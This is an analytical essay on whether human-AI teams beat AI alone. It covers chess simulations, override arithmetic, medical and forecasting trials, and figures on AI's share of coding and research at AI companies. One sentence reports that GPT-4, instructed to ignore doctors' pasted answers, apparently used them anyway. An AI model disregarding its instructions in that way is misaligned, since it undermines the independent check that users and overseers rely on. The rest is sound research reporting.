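The third was a neural network that started with no knowledge of chess. Its input was the position, without the two proposed moves, and its only output was "Maia" or "Leela". To train it, Shoresh and Loewenstein took positions where Maia and Leela proposed different moves and played out the game from each move, with the current manager choosing between the two engines from then on. They used the results to train the next version of the manager, then repeated the process.

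The fourth manager, the oracle, had information that no player could have during a real game. Whenever the two team members disagreed, it tried both moves against an exact copy of the opponent, with the better member continuing the game, and picked the move that led to the better result. Its purpose was to estimate how much the team could gain if someone always knew whose move to trust.

Each team played 1,000 games, one with each colour from each of 500 opening positions. A team's score is its wins plus half its draws, divided by the number of games. In the first experiment the two members were nearly equal.

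| Who chose the moves | Score |
|---|---|
| Leela alone | 0.3515 |
| Maia alone | 0.3995 |
| Random manager | Between the two |
| Expert manager, shallowest search | 0.4775 |
| Expert manager, best result with deeper search | 0.501 |
| Trained manager | 0.5435 |
| Oracle | 0.799 |

All the managers except the random one achieved synergy, because their teams scored more than Maia's 0.3995. The random manager's result shows that switching between two players is not enough by itself.

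Most surprisingly, the expert never scored much above 0.5 as a manager, although at its greatest search depth it would have scored 0.942 by playing the games itself. Shoresh and Loewenstein suggest that its knowledge made it a worse manager, because it evaluated each move as if an expert would play the rest of the game, when Maia and Leela would. A move that is excellent for an expert can be bad for a player who will miss the difficult follow-up.

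The trained manager had much less chess knowledge but had learned how this particular team performed. When Shoresh and Loewenstein examined the network, they found that it gave more weight to pieces than to empty squares, and more to pieces under attack than to other pieces, although nobody had taught it how the pieces move. It seems to have learned which kinds of position suited Maia and which suited Leela. They found no sign that it was predicting which moves the two would propose.

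They could not turn this knowledge into a simple rule. They described positions with 15 features that a chess player would recognise, such as the number of pawn groups and how freely the king could move. No single feature differed much between the positions where the manager chose Maia and those where it chose Leela. A large network that used all the features reached 0.47, but a simple weighted sum of them always chose the same player and so added nothing. If the same holds for people, a centaur player could not rely on advice such as "trust yourself in closed positions" and would need a lot of practice with her engine.

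These results give Kasparov's "process" a more definite meaning, which is knowing when each partner is likely to be right. Shoresh and Loewenstein also conclude that a person with no knowledge of chess would probably fail, because even their trained manager had to learn something about the game. This is compatible with Krakowski and colleagues' finding that extra chess skill made little difference. Their players already played well, with an average rating slightly above 1,800, so the finding can't be extended to beginners.

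### What happens as the gap widens

In the even team, the human stand-in was slightly the stronger member. To study a weaker human, Shoresh and Loewenstein paired the same Maia with three successively stronger versions of Leela. They strengthened the opponent too, so that Leela alone always scored about 0.5.

At the smallest of these three gaps, both the expert and the trained manager still produced a team that beat Leela alone, and this time the expert did better. At the two larger gaps, neither team beat Leela alone.

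The oracle's team, however, stayed well above Leela at all three gaps. Maia still proposed some moves that would have improved the team's results, but the other managers could not identify them. The oracle rarely chose Maia's moves, so a small number of decisions probably accounted for most of the gain. Shoresh and Loewenstein point out that this makes the manager's task hard to learn, because there are few examples in which the weaker partner makes an important difference.

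A team can therefore enter the AI period while its human member still has something to offer. The hybrid period ends when nobody can tell her few good suggestions from her many bad ones, so a better way of finding the good ones could, in principle, prolong it.

The oracle's score is not a realistic target, because the oracle knew exactly how the opponent would respond and could choose moves that this opponent would answer badly. It might have gained a great deal from any two players who disagreed often enough. Shoresh and Loewenstein did not run it with a second machine in Maia's place, so their results don't show how much of the gain depended on having a human-like partner.

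Unlike the simulated teams, real centaurs can also enter a move into the engine, look at the reply and change their minds, or compare several engines. But the manager in the simulation was trained with one fixed pair of players against one fixed opponent, whereas a person has to deal with new engines and new rivals. The simulation included no real people, so it doesn't show at what gap in strength they would stop being useful.

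### Why the option to accept is not enough

If a person always accepts the AI's choice, as the commenter under *Cyborg Periods* imagined, the team does no better or worse than the AI alone. To improve the result, she has to override the AI sometimes, and whether that helps depends on how well she judges when to do it.

Suppose an AI makes 100,000 decisions and gets 100 of them wrong. A reviewer corrects 80 of the 100 errors, but she also replaces 1% of the 99,900 correct decisions, or 999, with wrong ones. The team ends up with 1,019 errors (the 20 she missed plus the 999 she introduced), which is 919 more than the AI would have made alone.

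To break even, she could wrongly object to no more than 80 of the 99,900 correct decisions, or about one in 1,250.

The same calculation works for any AI and any reviewer. Let e be the AI's error rate, c the share of its errors that the person corrects, and f the share of its correct decisions that she spoils. The team does better than the AI alone only if

f < c × e / (1 − e)

As the AI improves, e falls and the limit on f falls with it. The table shows a reviewer who always catches 80% of the errors.

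| AI errors in 100,000 decisions | Errors she corrects | Highest rate of wrong objections that breaks even | Net effect if she spoils 1% of correct decisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 8,000 | 8.9% | +7,100 |
| 1,000 | 800 | 0.81% | −190 |
| 100 | 80 | 0.08% | −919 |
| 10 | 8 | 0.008% | −992 |

The reviewer in the last column is equally good in every row. She greatly improves the results of the AI that makes 10,000 errors, but makes them worse for the AI that makes 1,000. A person can therefore start to damage results she used to improve, without getting any worse at her job, because the AI has improved and she has not changed her habits.

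She could respond by objecting less often. If all errors are equally bad, a reviewer helps whenever more than half of her overrides are right. Someone who objects ten times in 100,000 decisions, and is right nine times, reduces the total number of errors by eight. That is a very small gain for the work of reviewing 100,000 decisions.

The AI's errors may also do more harm than the reviewer's. They might be dangerous, for example, while a wrong objection causes only a delay. In the example with 100 errors, the reviewer who spoils 999 decisions is still worth having if each error she corrects does at least 12.5 times as much harm as each decision she spoils. This argument is weaker in chess, because a wrong override can lose the game just as an engine's mistake can.

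### Being confident is not enough either

Telling the reviewer to override the AI only when she is very sure can fail, even if she judges her own reliability perfectly. Peng, Garg and Kleinberg (2024) proved a general result about such rules in *A No Free Lunch Theorem for Human-AI Collaboration*.

Peng and colleagues consider yes-or-no questions and two or more forecasters, who may be people or programs. Each forecaster is calibrated, so predictions made with 90% confidence are right 90% of the time. A fixed rule combines the forecasters' probabilities into a single answer, for example by averaging them, taking a majority vote or following the most confident forecaster. The researchers call a rule reliable if it never does worse than the least accurate forecaster in any situation. This is a low standard, since synergy requires beating the most accurate one.

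They proved that a reliable rule must essentially always follow the same forecaster. The only exception is when another forecaster is completely certain, giving a probability of exactly 0% or 100%.

An invented example with 225 cases shows how a sensible rule can go wrong. A person and an AI each state how sure they are, and the team follows the surer of the two.

| Number of cases | Person | AI | Team's answer |
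|---|---|---|---|
| 180 | 90% sure, right | 90% sure, right | Right |
| 20 | 90% sure, wrong | 80% sure, right | Wrong |
| 20 | 80% sure, right | 90% sure, wrong | Wrong |
| 5 | 80% sure, wrong | 80% sure, wrong | Wrong |

Both members of the team are perfectly calibrated. Each is right in 180 of the 200 cases where they are 90% sure, and in 20 of the 25 where they are 80% sure. Alone, each would get 200 of the 225 cases right, or 89%. The team follows whichever member is surer and gets only 180 right, or 80%, because the surer member is wrong whenever the two disagree.

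A person's 90% confidence is an average over all the cases in which she feels that sure, and the AI agrees with her in most of them. To decide whether to override the AI, she needs to know how often she is right when it disagrees with her, which the 90% doesn't measure.

Peng and colleagues prove that every rule of this kind fails in some possible situation, but a team may never meet that situation, so the result does not show that teams usually fail. The theorem also covers only rules based solely on the stated probabilities. A team can do better if it keeps a record of who was right in past disagreements and learns from it. The trained manager in Shoresh and Loewenstein's simulation had this kind of information.

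Such a record becomes harder to build as the AI improves. If the AI makes 100 errors in 100,000 decisions, someone has to check about 1,000 decisions to find one error. The same shortage of examples made the manager's task so difficult when Leela was much stronger than Maia.

The exception for certainty suggests a smaller role for the person. Peng and colleagues propose that one side make the decisions and the other step in only to correct obvious mistakes. In a standard example from psychology, the broken-leg problem, a statistical formula predicts that a man will go to the cinema tonight, but an observer knows that he has just broken his leg. She is right to override the formula because she has a fact that it lacks and that almost settles the question.

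But people see too many broken legs. Dawes and colleagues concluded that clinicians who were free to depart from a formula "apparently identify too many 'exceptions'", as quoted in CogSci Summaries, a collection of notes on research papers. The clinicians were more accurate overall when they relied on the formula alone. In the terms of the earlier calculation, their rate of wrong objections was too high.

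### Programs that choose between programs

Chess players have composed positions that a person can work out but a strong engine misjudges. Some are fortresses, in which an engine that counts the pieces rates the position as a win, while a person can see that it is a draw. *Diversifying AI* (Zahavy, Veeriah and colleagues, 2023), a Google DeepMind study, reports that people can solve most of these puzzles even though they are weaker players than the engines overall.

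The DeepMind researchers tested a quickly trained version of AlphaZero on 53 such puzzles, many of them related to a position by the mathematician Roger Penrose. It solved fewer than 4%. After it practised by playing against itself from the puzzle positions, without seeing the solutions, it solved 96%. This suggests that a person's advantage on a known type of puzzle may last only until someone adds that type to the training. But when the program practised on one Penrose position and then faced a different one, it solved only about 12%.

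These positions rarely matter in a normal game because people composed them to trick computers, and Zahavy and colleagues note that they are becoming harder to find. A centaur may play for a very long time before meeting one.

In February 2024 Tyler Cowen argued, in Marginal Revolution's *“Centaur chess” is now run by computers*, that the human's main contribution to centaur chess had usually been to decide which engine to follow in a given position when the engines disagreed. As engines grew stronger, that decision stopped being worth making. Cowen thought it had become important again because modern engines work on quite different principles, but he said a program now made it.

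He was referring to the system built by Zahavy and colleagues, who trained a team of ten AlphaZero players within one neural network. One player was rewarded only for winning. The other nine were also rewarded for reaching positions that differed from their teammates', so they developed different styles and tended to play different openings.

To choose a move, each player searches ahead and estimates how good its position is. An automatic rule then compares these estimates and selects one player's move. The simplest version takes the player with the highest estimate. Another first subtracts an allowance for uncertainty from each estimate. In most of their experiments, the researchers used a version that finds the players whose estimates are close to the highest and picks the one with the lowest estimate among them, which guards against players that are too optimistic.

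In matches, the team was 50 Elo points stronger than a single AlphaZero trained on the same number of games, which corresponds to an expected score of about 57%. The team's best player alone was 30 points stronger than AlphaZero, so choosing between the players added about 20 points. Different players did better in different openings, and the rule for choosing between them made some use of this.

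The rule serves the same function as the manager in Shoresh and Loewenstein's simulation, but this team has no human-like player. Diversity was useful here too, and all of it came from machines, so if an engine needs a partner with different strengths, another engine can fill that role.

Cowen's remark goes somewhat further than the experiment. All ten players were versions of AlphaZero, so the study did not test a choice between engines built on different principles, such as AlphaZero and Stockfish. The study also did not have a person choose between the ten players, so there is no direct evidence that the rule chooses better than an experienced centaur would. But the study does show that a program can choose well enough to improve on the best player in its team, and it can do so at every move without getting tired or running short of time.

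## Do human-AI teams beat AI alone outside games?

No freestyle chess tournament compared teams with their own equipment running alone, but researchers in other fields have often compared human-AI teams with the same AI working alone. A 2024 meta-analysis by Vaccaro and colleagues in *Nature Human Behaviour* pools 106 such experiments from papers published between January 2020 and June 2023, before the current generation of AI. Many experiments tested several conditions, so the analysis contains 370 results.

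The tasks used different scales, so Vaccaro and colleagues converted each result into standard deviations, a measure of how widely scores spread around their average. The average team did 0.64 standard deviations better than people alone (positive augmentation) but 0.23 worse than either people or AI alone, whichever did better (negative synergy). If scores follow a bell curve, that puts the typical team at about the 41st percentile of the better side's scores.

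| Results included | Average synergy | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| All | −0.23 | −0.39 to −0.07 |
| Decision tasks | −0.27 | −0.44 to −0.10 |
| Creation tasks | +0.19 | −0.09 to +0.48 |
| People better than the AI when each works alone | +0.46 | +0.28 to +0.66 |
| AI better than people when each works alone | −0.54 | −0.71 to −0.37 |

In decision tasks people choose from a fixed set of options, while in creation tasks they produce something open-ended, such as a text or an image. The gain on creation tasks comes from only 34 results and could be due to chance, although the difference between the two kinds of task is statistically significant. Vaccaro and colleagues suspect that creative work contains routine parts that an AI can take over. In most of the decision tasks, by contrast, the AI and the person each made the whole decision, and the person then made the final choice.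 Only three experiments assigned the person and the AI separate parts of the task in advance. Their average synergy was +0.22, but the estimate is too uncertain to show a gain.

The last two rows of the table matter most for whether teams last. Teams gained when the person was stronger and lost when the AI was. If this pattern holds as AI improves, a team should go from a gain to a loss around when the AI overtakes its human member. However, the analysis compares different experiments rather than following one task over time, so the tasks on which AI was ahead may also differ in other ways.

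People also benefited most from the AI in the experiments where it was better than they were at the task, with an average augmentation of 0.74. A worker in that position sees her results improve greatly and has no reason to suspect that the AI would have done better alone.

### Doctors with a chatbot

The experiments in the meta-analysis end shortly after OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023. Later that year, Goh, Gallo and colleagues (2024) tested GPT-4 with 50 American doctors in *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning*. All of the doctors could use their usual resources, such as Google and medical reference sites, and a randomly chosen half could also use GPT-4.

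The doctors had an hour for up to six written cases based on real patients. For each case, they named three possible diagnoses, gave the evidence for and against each one, chose the most likely and proposed next steps. Graders marked all of this without knowing which group an answer came from. The median score was 76% for doctors with GPT-4 and 74% for those without it, a difference that could easily be due to chance. GPT-4 alone had a median of 92%, 16 points higher than the doctors who used it.

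The score for GPT-4 alone comes from only three runs through the six cases. The researchers had also refined their prompt beforehand, while more than half of the doctors had never used such a system or used one less than once a month. The gap might be explained by doctors prompting poorly or sticking to their first impression. But *Augmentation or erosion?*, a critical review of AI in clinical reasoning, points out that the trial tested neither explanation.

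In a related trial, 92 doctors described how they would manage five patients, a task with less clear-cut answers than diagnosis. *Calibrated Reliance on Large Language Models for Personalized Surgical Care* reports that GPT-4 raised their scores by 6.5 percentage points, which is augmentation, and added about two minutes per case. On synergy, *AI Consilium* (2026), a paper on medical second opinions from AI, notes that doctors with GPT-4 did not automatically outperform GPT-4 alone.

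### Training, workflow and uptake

Three later trials bear on whether better training or a better way of working would close the gap.

The first took place in Pakistan, and *The impact of large language models on diagnostic reasoning among LLM-trained physicians* reports its results. All the doctors received training in AI, including language models, before the researchers randomly gave some of them access to one.

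In the second trial, *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial*, Everett, Bunning and colleagues gave the cases from Goh and colleagues' trial to a different group of 70 doctors and used the same marking scheme, but changed the workflow. They instructed a version of GPT-4 to analyse each case itself, compare its analysis with the doctor's and comment on where the two disagreed. Some doctors saw the AI's analysis before forming their own, and others saw it afterwards.

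For the third, Bentegeac, Le Guellec and colleagues (2026), in *Randomized Controlled Trial of Large Language Model–Assisted Diagnostic Accuracy in Nephrology*, recruited 97 participants, most of them kidney specialists. Those in the AI group answered first, then saw a prepared suggestion from GPT-5 and could revise their answer. An answer counted as right if its three listed diagnoses included the correct one.

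| Trial | Doctors without AI | Doctors with AI | AI alone | Team minus AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goh and colleagues | 74% | 76% | 92% | −16 |
| *The impact of large language models on diagnostic reasoning among LLM-trained physicians* | 42.6% | 71.4% | about 83% | −11.5 |
| Everett and colleagues, AI first | 75% | 85% | 87% | −2 |
| Everett and colleagues, doctor first | 75% | 82% | 87% | −5 |
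| Bentegeac and colleagues | 37.2% | 57.5% | 77.1% | −19.6 |

None of the teams beat the AI. The trials used different cases and measures, so only Goh's and Everett's rows are roughly comparable.

Training may have narrowed the gap in Pakistan, but it did not close it. Every doctor in the trial took the course, so the trial cannot separate the effect of training from the effect of having the AI.

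With the new workflow, teams came much closer to the AI's performance, and Everett and colleagues found no statistically significant difference between either kind of team and the AI alone. But the AI's score comes from just 30 of its answers, according to *From Tool to Teammate* (2025), the preprint of the trial, so this doesn't prove the teams matched the AI. Even if the gap did close, the doctors may have just accepted more of the AI's answers.

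The trial also found a problem with asking an AI for a second opinion. When the doctor went first, she pasted her answers into the system along with the case. The AI was instructed to ignore them at first, but it seems to have used them anyway. In a sample of cases, its supposedly independent list contained all three of the doctor's diagnoses 48% of the time, compared with 3% when it had not seen any. An AI that repeats a doctor's ideas is less likely to catch her mistakes.

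Bentegeac and colleagues tracked how doctors responded to individual suggestions from GPT-5. In 178 responses, the doctor was wrong at first and GPT-5 was right. The doctors corrected 85 of these and left 93 wrong. Only one of 69 initially correct answers became wrong after an incorrect suggestion. These doctors lost most of their points by rejecting good advice, the same weakness that made the reviewer harmful in the earlier override calculation.

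The 2026 update of *First, do NOHARM* (Wu, Nateghi Haredasht and colleagues, 2025) reports a similar result with a newer model. In its trial, 101 general doctors wrote treatment plans for the kind of cases they would normally refer to a specialist. Access to GPT-5.4 improved their plans, but the plans still scored lower than those of leading models working alone. Many doctors barely used it, and those who did use it averaged fewer than two exchanges per case. They often left out appropriate steps that GPT-5.4 had suggested.

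Wu and colleagues calculated how good the plans would have been if the doctors had added all of the AI's suggestions to their own. These combined plans would have beaten both the doctors' plans and GPT-5.4's suggestions alone, so the doctors and the AI made partly different errors. This is the best sign in these trials that doctors still had something to add. But the doctors used GPT-5.4 in short conversations, so the calculation does not show that the combined plans would have beaten a leading model given a good prompt and the whole case.

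Some studies do find synergy. *Physician-revised AI-generated drafts are associated with higher ratings of written explanations* is a single-hospital study of explanations of end-of-life care. Thirty health professionals rated the texts for medical validity. An estimated 85% of AI drafts revised by doctors would score at least 4, compared with 65% of texts by doctors alone and 53% of those by AI alone. We would expect a gain from both patterns in the meta-analysis, because this was a creation task and the AI was no better at it than the doctors.

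Reversing the roles, so that the person advises the AI, may also help. *Human-AI Collaboration Lifts Diagnostic Decisions*, a trade report, describes research by Lam and colleagues in which doctors' input improved AI models' diagnoses of complex cases. In this role, the person supplies information or ideas and doesn't have to decide whether to overrule the AI.

Reviews of medical research find that such gains are not typical. *Human–large language model collaboration in clinical medicine* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) found only ten suitable peer-reviewed studies of language models, and in those that also tested AI alone, the team did not always outperform it. A meta-analysis by Liu and colleagues covered 52 studies of health-care AI of all kinds. According to *Large Language Models in Clinical Trial Recruitment*, it found that teams outperformed both clinicians alone and AI alone less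 often than expected. Teams did better when clinicians considered the AI's output alongside their own assessment than when one handed over to the other.

### How averaging can use a weaker forecaster

The doctors in these trials had to decide which suggestions to accept. Forecasting can be simpler. The human and the AI each make a prediction and a formula combines the two, so nobody has to judge who is right.

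Suppose an AI and a person both predict the number of visitors to each of four exhibitions. The table shows their errors in thousands of visitors, with a plus sign for a prediction that was too high.

| Exhibition | AI's error | Person's error | Error of their average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | +10 | +15 | +12.5 |
| 2 | −10 | +15 | +2.5 |
| 3 | +10 | −15 | −2.5 |
| 4 | −10 | −15 | −12.5 |
| Mean squared error | 100 | 225 | 81.25 |

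The person's predictions are worse than the AI's every time, but the average of the two is more accurate than the AI's alone. Her errors are unrelated to the AI's, so their errors nearly cancel out on two of the four exhibitions. The team has a synergy of 18.75 when measured by squared error, which gives large errors more weight.

Now suppose the AI improves until it is off by only 5 each time, in the same directions as before, while the person stays the same.

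| Forecast | Mean squared error |
|---|---|
| Improved AI alone | 25 |
| Equal average of the AI and the person | 62.5 |
| 90% AI, 10% person | 22.5 |
| Equal average of the AI and a second, equally good AI with unrelated errors | 12.5 |

Averaging the two predictions equally, which used to help, now makes the result much less accurate. The person's prediction still helps if it gets a tenth of the weight, the best possible share in this example, but the gain has shrunk from 18.75 to 2.5. Even that gain depends on her errors being uncorrelated with the AI's. If the correlation rises to one third, the best weight for her prediction is zero.

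For two forecasters who are right on average and whose errors are unrelated, the best weight for the person is

person's weight = AI's mean squared error / (AI's mean squared error + person's mean squared error)

This weight shrinks as the AI improves but never reaches zero, so in theory she always adds something. In practice, someone has to estimate the weight from past forecasts, and a small error in that estimate can reduce accuracy by more than her input improves it.

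Another difficulty is that a second AI could take her place, as the last row of the table shows. Two AIs often share many of their errors, but in this example a second AI as good as the first would be a better partner than she is unless the correlation between the two AIs' errors exceeded 0.8.

Forecasting research supports the general principle. *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction* (2026), a survey, reports that a weaker forecaster with unrelated errors can add more than a stronger one that duplicates what the group already has. *Diversity is the Strength of the AI Crowd* (2026), from the forecasting company Mantic, applies this idea to groups made up only of AI models. *Two Heads Are Better Than One* (2026) notes that leading models' forecasts can be highly correlated, so the benefit depends on which models are in the group. Wu and colleagues saw a similar effect in medicine,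 where teams of models from different companies did better than models from one company reviewing their own work.

### Do mixed forecasts still beat AI?

Studies from 2024 and 2025 found gains from adding people, and *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026) summarises two of them. Schoenegger and colleagues showed language models the median forecast of a human crowd, which made the models 17% to 28% more accurate. They compared AI with and without human information, so the result shows that the crowd's forecast contained information the models lacked. Abels and Lenaerts tested groups of 2 to 16 respondents. Mixed groups beat both all-human and all-AI groups because the AIs were individually more accurate, while the people differed more from one another.

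*The Strategic Foresight of LLMs* (2026) found no such gain in a tournament to predict how well business ventures would do. The combined predictions of the best human forecaster and the best AI, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, had a correlation of 0.67 with the actual results, lower than Gemini's alone. Every larger combination also did worse than Gemini, including one with all the people and all 20 AI models. But nobody could have known beforehand that Gemini would be the best forecaster, so combining predictions may still be sensible. The people and AIs also made their predictions separately, and people who worked with an AI during the task might have done better.

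Meanwhile AI forecasters were improving fast. *The Wisdom of Deliberating AI Crowds* (2025) cited a public tournament in which human experts beat AI systems by a significant margin. In February 2026 the forecasting platform Metaculus (2026) said that its professional forecasters were still ahead, but projected that AI would pass them by mid-2027. In July the Forecasting Research Institute suggested that AI had matched superforecasters, the most accurate human forecasters, on the institute's own questions. Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters* reported that an AI won the seasonal Metaculus Cup for the first time on September 5. AIs also came second and fifth, and people came third and fourth.

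The Cup ranked entrants against one another and did not test combinations of them, so an AI could win and still make better predictions when combined with a good human forecaster. Averaging helps most when the forecasters are about equally accurate. If two forecasters are equally accurate and their errors are unrelated, their average has half the squared error of either one.

The errors of people and AI may be growing more alike, though. Telling the Future's *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026), written by a forecaster who works with the AI company Preseen, says that top human forecasters already use AI to find information and add to their analysis. Some of the people in the Cup were therefore probably working as human-AI teams. AI help can make each forecaster more accurate but leave less to gain from combining their forecasts. *Human-AI Collaboration for Estimating Scientific Replicability*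 (2026) cites a study in which AI advice improved individual judgements but made the crowd as a whole less accurate.

Combining people and AI helped in the earlier cases when the people outperformed the AI or had different information. The venture tournament shows that the gain can disappear once one AI is well ahead. Whether the best human forecasters would still improve the best AI systems of late 2026 depends mainly on how different their errors are, which the Cup standings don't show.

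### Work that the test cases leave out

In the medical trials, "AI alone" started from a file that people had prepared. For Goh and colleagues' cases, clinicians had interviewed and examined the patients, ordered tests and summarised the findings. The researchers then chose cases that were neither too simple nor extremely rare, and replaced phrases that would give away the diagnosis with plainer descriptions. Goh and colleagues say their test does not measure how well anyone interviews patients or collects data. The scores compare people and AI on one step in the middle of a doctor's work, much as the results of automatic games between chess engines did not show the work of the people who had prepared the opening books.

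More realistic tests seem to favour people. Bentegeac and colleagues cite a review of 4,609 studies of language models in medicine, which found that the models beat their human counterparts in only a third of direct comparisons, and less often as the tasks became more realistic and the clinicians more experienced. Wu and colleagues tested models on real requests from doctors to specialists, but filled in missing details to make each case answerable. Every model did worse when they changed details that should not have affected the advice.

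Studies in working clinics cover the clinician's whole job, but they usually have no AI-alone group because the AI cannot examine the patient. *AI-based Clinical Decision Support* (2025) compared clinicians with and without an AI safety check over 39,849 visits to clinics in Nairobi. Those with the check made 16% fewer diagnostic errors. *Does LLM Assistance Improve Healthcare Delivery?* compared health workers' care plans in Nigeria before and after AI feedback, and on-site doctors assessed the same patients. Both comparisons measure only how AI assistance affects human performance.

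*Human-AI Collaboration in Radiology* (Goldsmith-Pinkham, 2026) tracked more than 100,000 scans for pulmonary embolism, a blockage in an artery of the lung, in a hospital system. Radiologists at first rejected 30% of the cases that the AI flagged, but only 12% by the second year. When they diagnosed an embolism that the AI had not found, the radiologist and the AI agreed in 54% of follow-up scans within 30 days that there was none. Some of the original diagnoses may have been mistakes, but treatment may also have cleared some of the blockages. The study does not settle whether radiologists rejected fewer cases because they had learned when to trust the AI or because they were checking it less carefully.

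Forecasting tournaments also leave out part of the work, because the organisers write the questions. A government is more likely to ask how a policy would change the chances of an event than whether the event will happen. According to Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, the Forecasting Research Institute found about a year earlier that AI did significantly worse on such conditional questions. Experts there thought AI was still behind top superforecasters on them, though improving.

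Choosing which questions to ask may not remain a human task either. In Hürriyet Daily News' *Startups are betting on AI to predict the future*, Toby Shevlane, a co-founder of Mantic, says that the most advanced models can also write their own questions about the future and then estimate the probabilities. A tournament could test how accurate those estimates are, but it would take a different kind of study to find out whether the questions are as useful to a decision-maker as the ones people would have asked.

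## How much of the work in human-AI organisations does AI now do?

In the medical and forecasting experiments, researchers gave people and AI the same task and marked the answers. Companies rarely do this with their own work, but some publish figures such as the percentage of their code that AI writes or of their research that it carries out. These percentages have risen fast, but they don't necessarily mean that people will eventually have nothing left to do. AI companies publish the most detailed figures and probably use AI more heavily than almost anyone else, so if teams are shedding their human members, we should see it there first.

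### Shares of code

In October 2024 Google said that AI generated more than 25% of its new code, and it later raised the figure to 50% and then 75%. Google's engineers review and accept this code before it goes into use. The percentage does not distinguish between a line that an engineer accepted as an autocomplete suggestion and a whole program that an AI agent (a system that carries out multi-step tasks by itself) wrote from a short request, so the same 75% could describe very different divisions of labour.

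According to *When AI builds itself*, by Anthropic, the developer of the AI model Claude, Claude wrote more than 80% of the lines of code added to the company's shared production codebase as of May 2026, up from a low single-digit percentage before February 2025. Anthropic calculates this share by dividing the added lines it can trace to Claude by all added lines. People wrote only some of the remaining lines, which make up less than 20% of the total, because the remainder also includes lines by Claude that Anthropic cannot trace and code that other software generated automatically.

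Anthropic's leaders have also said that AI writes 90% or more of the company's code, but they were counting scripts and experimental code. Redwood Research's *Is 90% of code at Anthropic being written by AIs?* disputed an early version of that claim in late 2025. Fortune (2026) reported in January that Boris Cherny, who leads work on Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, said AI wrote 100% of his code. It also reported a company spokesperson's figures of 70% to 90% for the whole company and about 90% for Claude Code itself.

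Other estimates are much lower. Microsoft's chief executive said in April 2025 that AI generated about 30% of the company's code. Fortune cites a study in the journal *Science* that put the share at about 29% for Python functions from the United States on the code-sharing site GitHub.

AI's share can also rise without people writing any less. In the second quarter of 2026, the typical Anthropic engineer merged eight times as many lines of code a day as in 2024. If Claude wrote 80% of those lines, the other 20% would still be 1.6 times an engineer's entire daily output in 2024 (0.2 × 8). Engineers are probably not writing more than before, because Claude's true share is above 80% and some of the other lines are generated automatically. But much of the rise in Claude's share comes from growth in the total.

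Some of that growth is work that nobody would otherwise have done. In April 2026, for example, Claude made over 800 fixes that reduced one class of errors by a factor of a thousand. The engineer who oversaw the work estimated that a person would have needed four years.

### What it means for Claude to "lead"

Besides writing code, researchers building an AI model decide which experiments to run and interpret the results. In September 2026 Anthropic published a broader measure, the R&D Automation Index, based on a scale from the research organisation Epoch AI. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* explains the main levels.

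| Level | Who does what |
|---|---|
| AL0 | AI has no part in the work |
| AL3, "collaborates" | AI does large portions of a task under close human direction |
| AL4, "leads" | AI does most of a task from a high-level prompt while a person supervises |
| AL5 | AI does everything, from identifying the problem to putting the solution into use |

Claude led under 1% of Anthropic's AI research and development in February 2026 and 26% in August. More than 90% of the work was at AL3 or above. Besides the 26% that Claude led, this includes at least 64% in which it did a good deal of the work under close direction. None of the work Anthropic measured reached AL5. *Anthropic says Claude 'leads' 26 percent of its AI R&D work* (Campbell, 2026) quotes the company's statement that Claude was not operating fully autonomously.

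"Leads" is slightly misleading for AL4, because the person still sets the goal and can stop the work. Ghaffary's *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development* uses "drives", which suggests even more independence. The index measures who carries out the work and gives little information about who has authority over it.

Anthropic based the index on internal records, including Slack messages, and had its own models do the rating. The models might overrate work by other versions of Claude. The records could also overstate AI's contribution, since an agent leaves a record of every step it takes, while two researchers who settle a question over lunch may leave none. A small bias could not explain a rise from under 1% to 26%, but the exact figure is less reliable than the direction of the change.

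### What people still do

OpenAI announced in September 2026 that it had built an automated "research intern". OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) uses the term for a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. People still choose what the company studies and which findings it follows up, and they have the final say on whether to expand, halt or release a system.

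By mid-August, agents in OpenAI's research organisation ran for 3.1 eight-hour workdays for every workday of human labour. Until June, their total running time had been below the human total. By hours alone, AI would now be doing about 76% of the work (3.1 out of 4.1). But an agent can spend hours on a failed attempt, and a researcher can redirect a project in ten minutes. eWeek's *OpenAI's AI Research Intern Is Here* points out that the 3.1 figure describes how much work OpenAI hands to agents, not how many researchers they could replace.

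OpenAI also found that, over the previous six months, people had intervened at least once in more than half of the agents' successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours. An AI classifier produced these figures, and OpenAI left out tasks with an uncertain outcome. The figures don't show how many tasks would have failed without the intervention, since a researcher may have corrected a fatal mistake or just asked for a different chart. Still, they suggest that successful work of this length usually involved both a person and an agent.

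Some human roles have nearly disappeared. Several OpenAI teams used to hold office hours for researchers whose experiments had broken down. Attendance fell in 2026 as researchers took these problems to agents, and one team stopped holding the sessions and moved on to other improvements. High-level planning still makes up a minimal fraction of the text that agents produce, but this may understate their role in planning, because a decision about what to study next takes few words even when it matters a great deal.

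Three projects show the division of labour more concretely. In the first, Anthropic asked a group of Claude agents to work on an open problem in AI safety: whether a weaker model can reliably supervise a stronger one. A score of 0% matched the weak supervisor's own performance, and 100% matched the strong model's performance after training on correct answers. Two human researchers reached about 23% in a week. The agents designed every experiment and reached 97% in a combined 800 hours, using about $18,000 of computing. However, people had chosen the problem and written the scoring rules, and the result did not transfer cleanly to full-size models.

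The second comes from *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis and colleagues, 2026), which gave agents the research questions of two unpublished papers. The agents did all the engineering. The papers' original authors then reviewed the results and rejected both. Two cases are too few to establish a general failure rate, but they show that an agent can do all the engineering on a project and still not produce research that specialists accept.

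In the third, Jarred Sumner used AI to port Bun, a program that runs JavaScript code. Porting means rewriting a working program for a different language or system. One engineer supervised about 50 workflows, a far higher ratio of AI to human labour than in OpenAI's research organisation.

The agents did best where someone could specify success in advance. Anthropic's safety problem had a numerical score, and anyone porting a program can compare the new version's behaviour with the old one's. Kirgis and colleagues' questions had no comparable check, so people who knew the subject had to judge the results. This fits Fourati and colleagues' argument that some tasks have no complete standard at the start.

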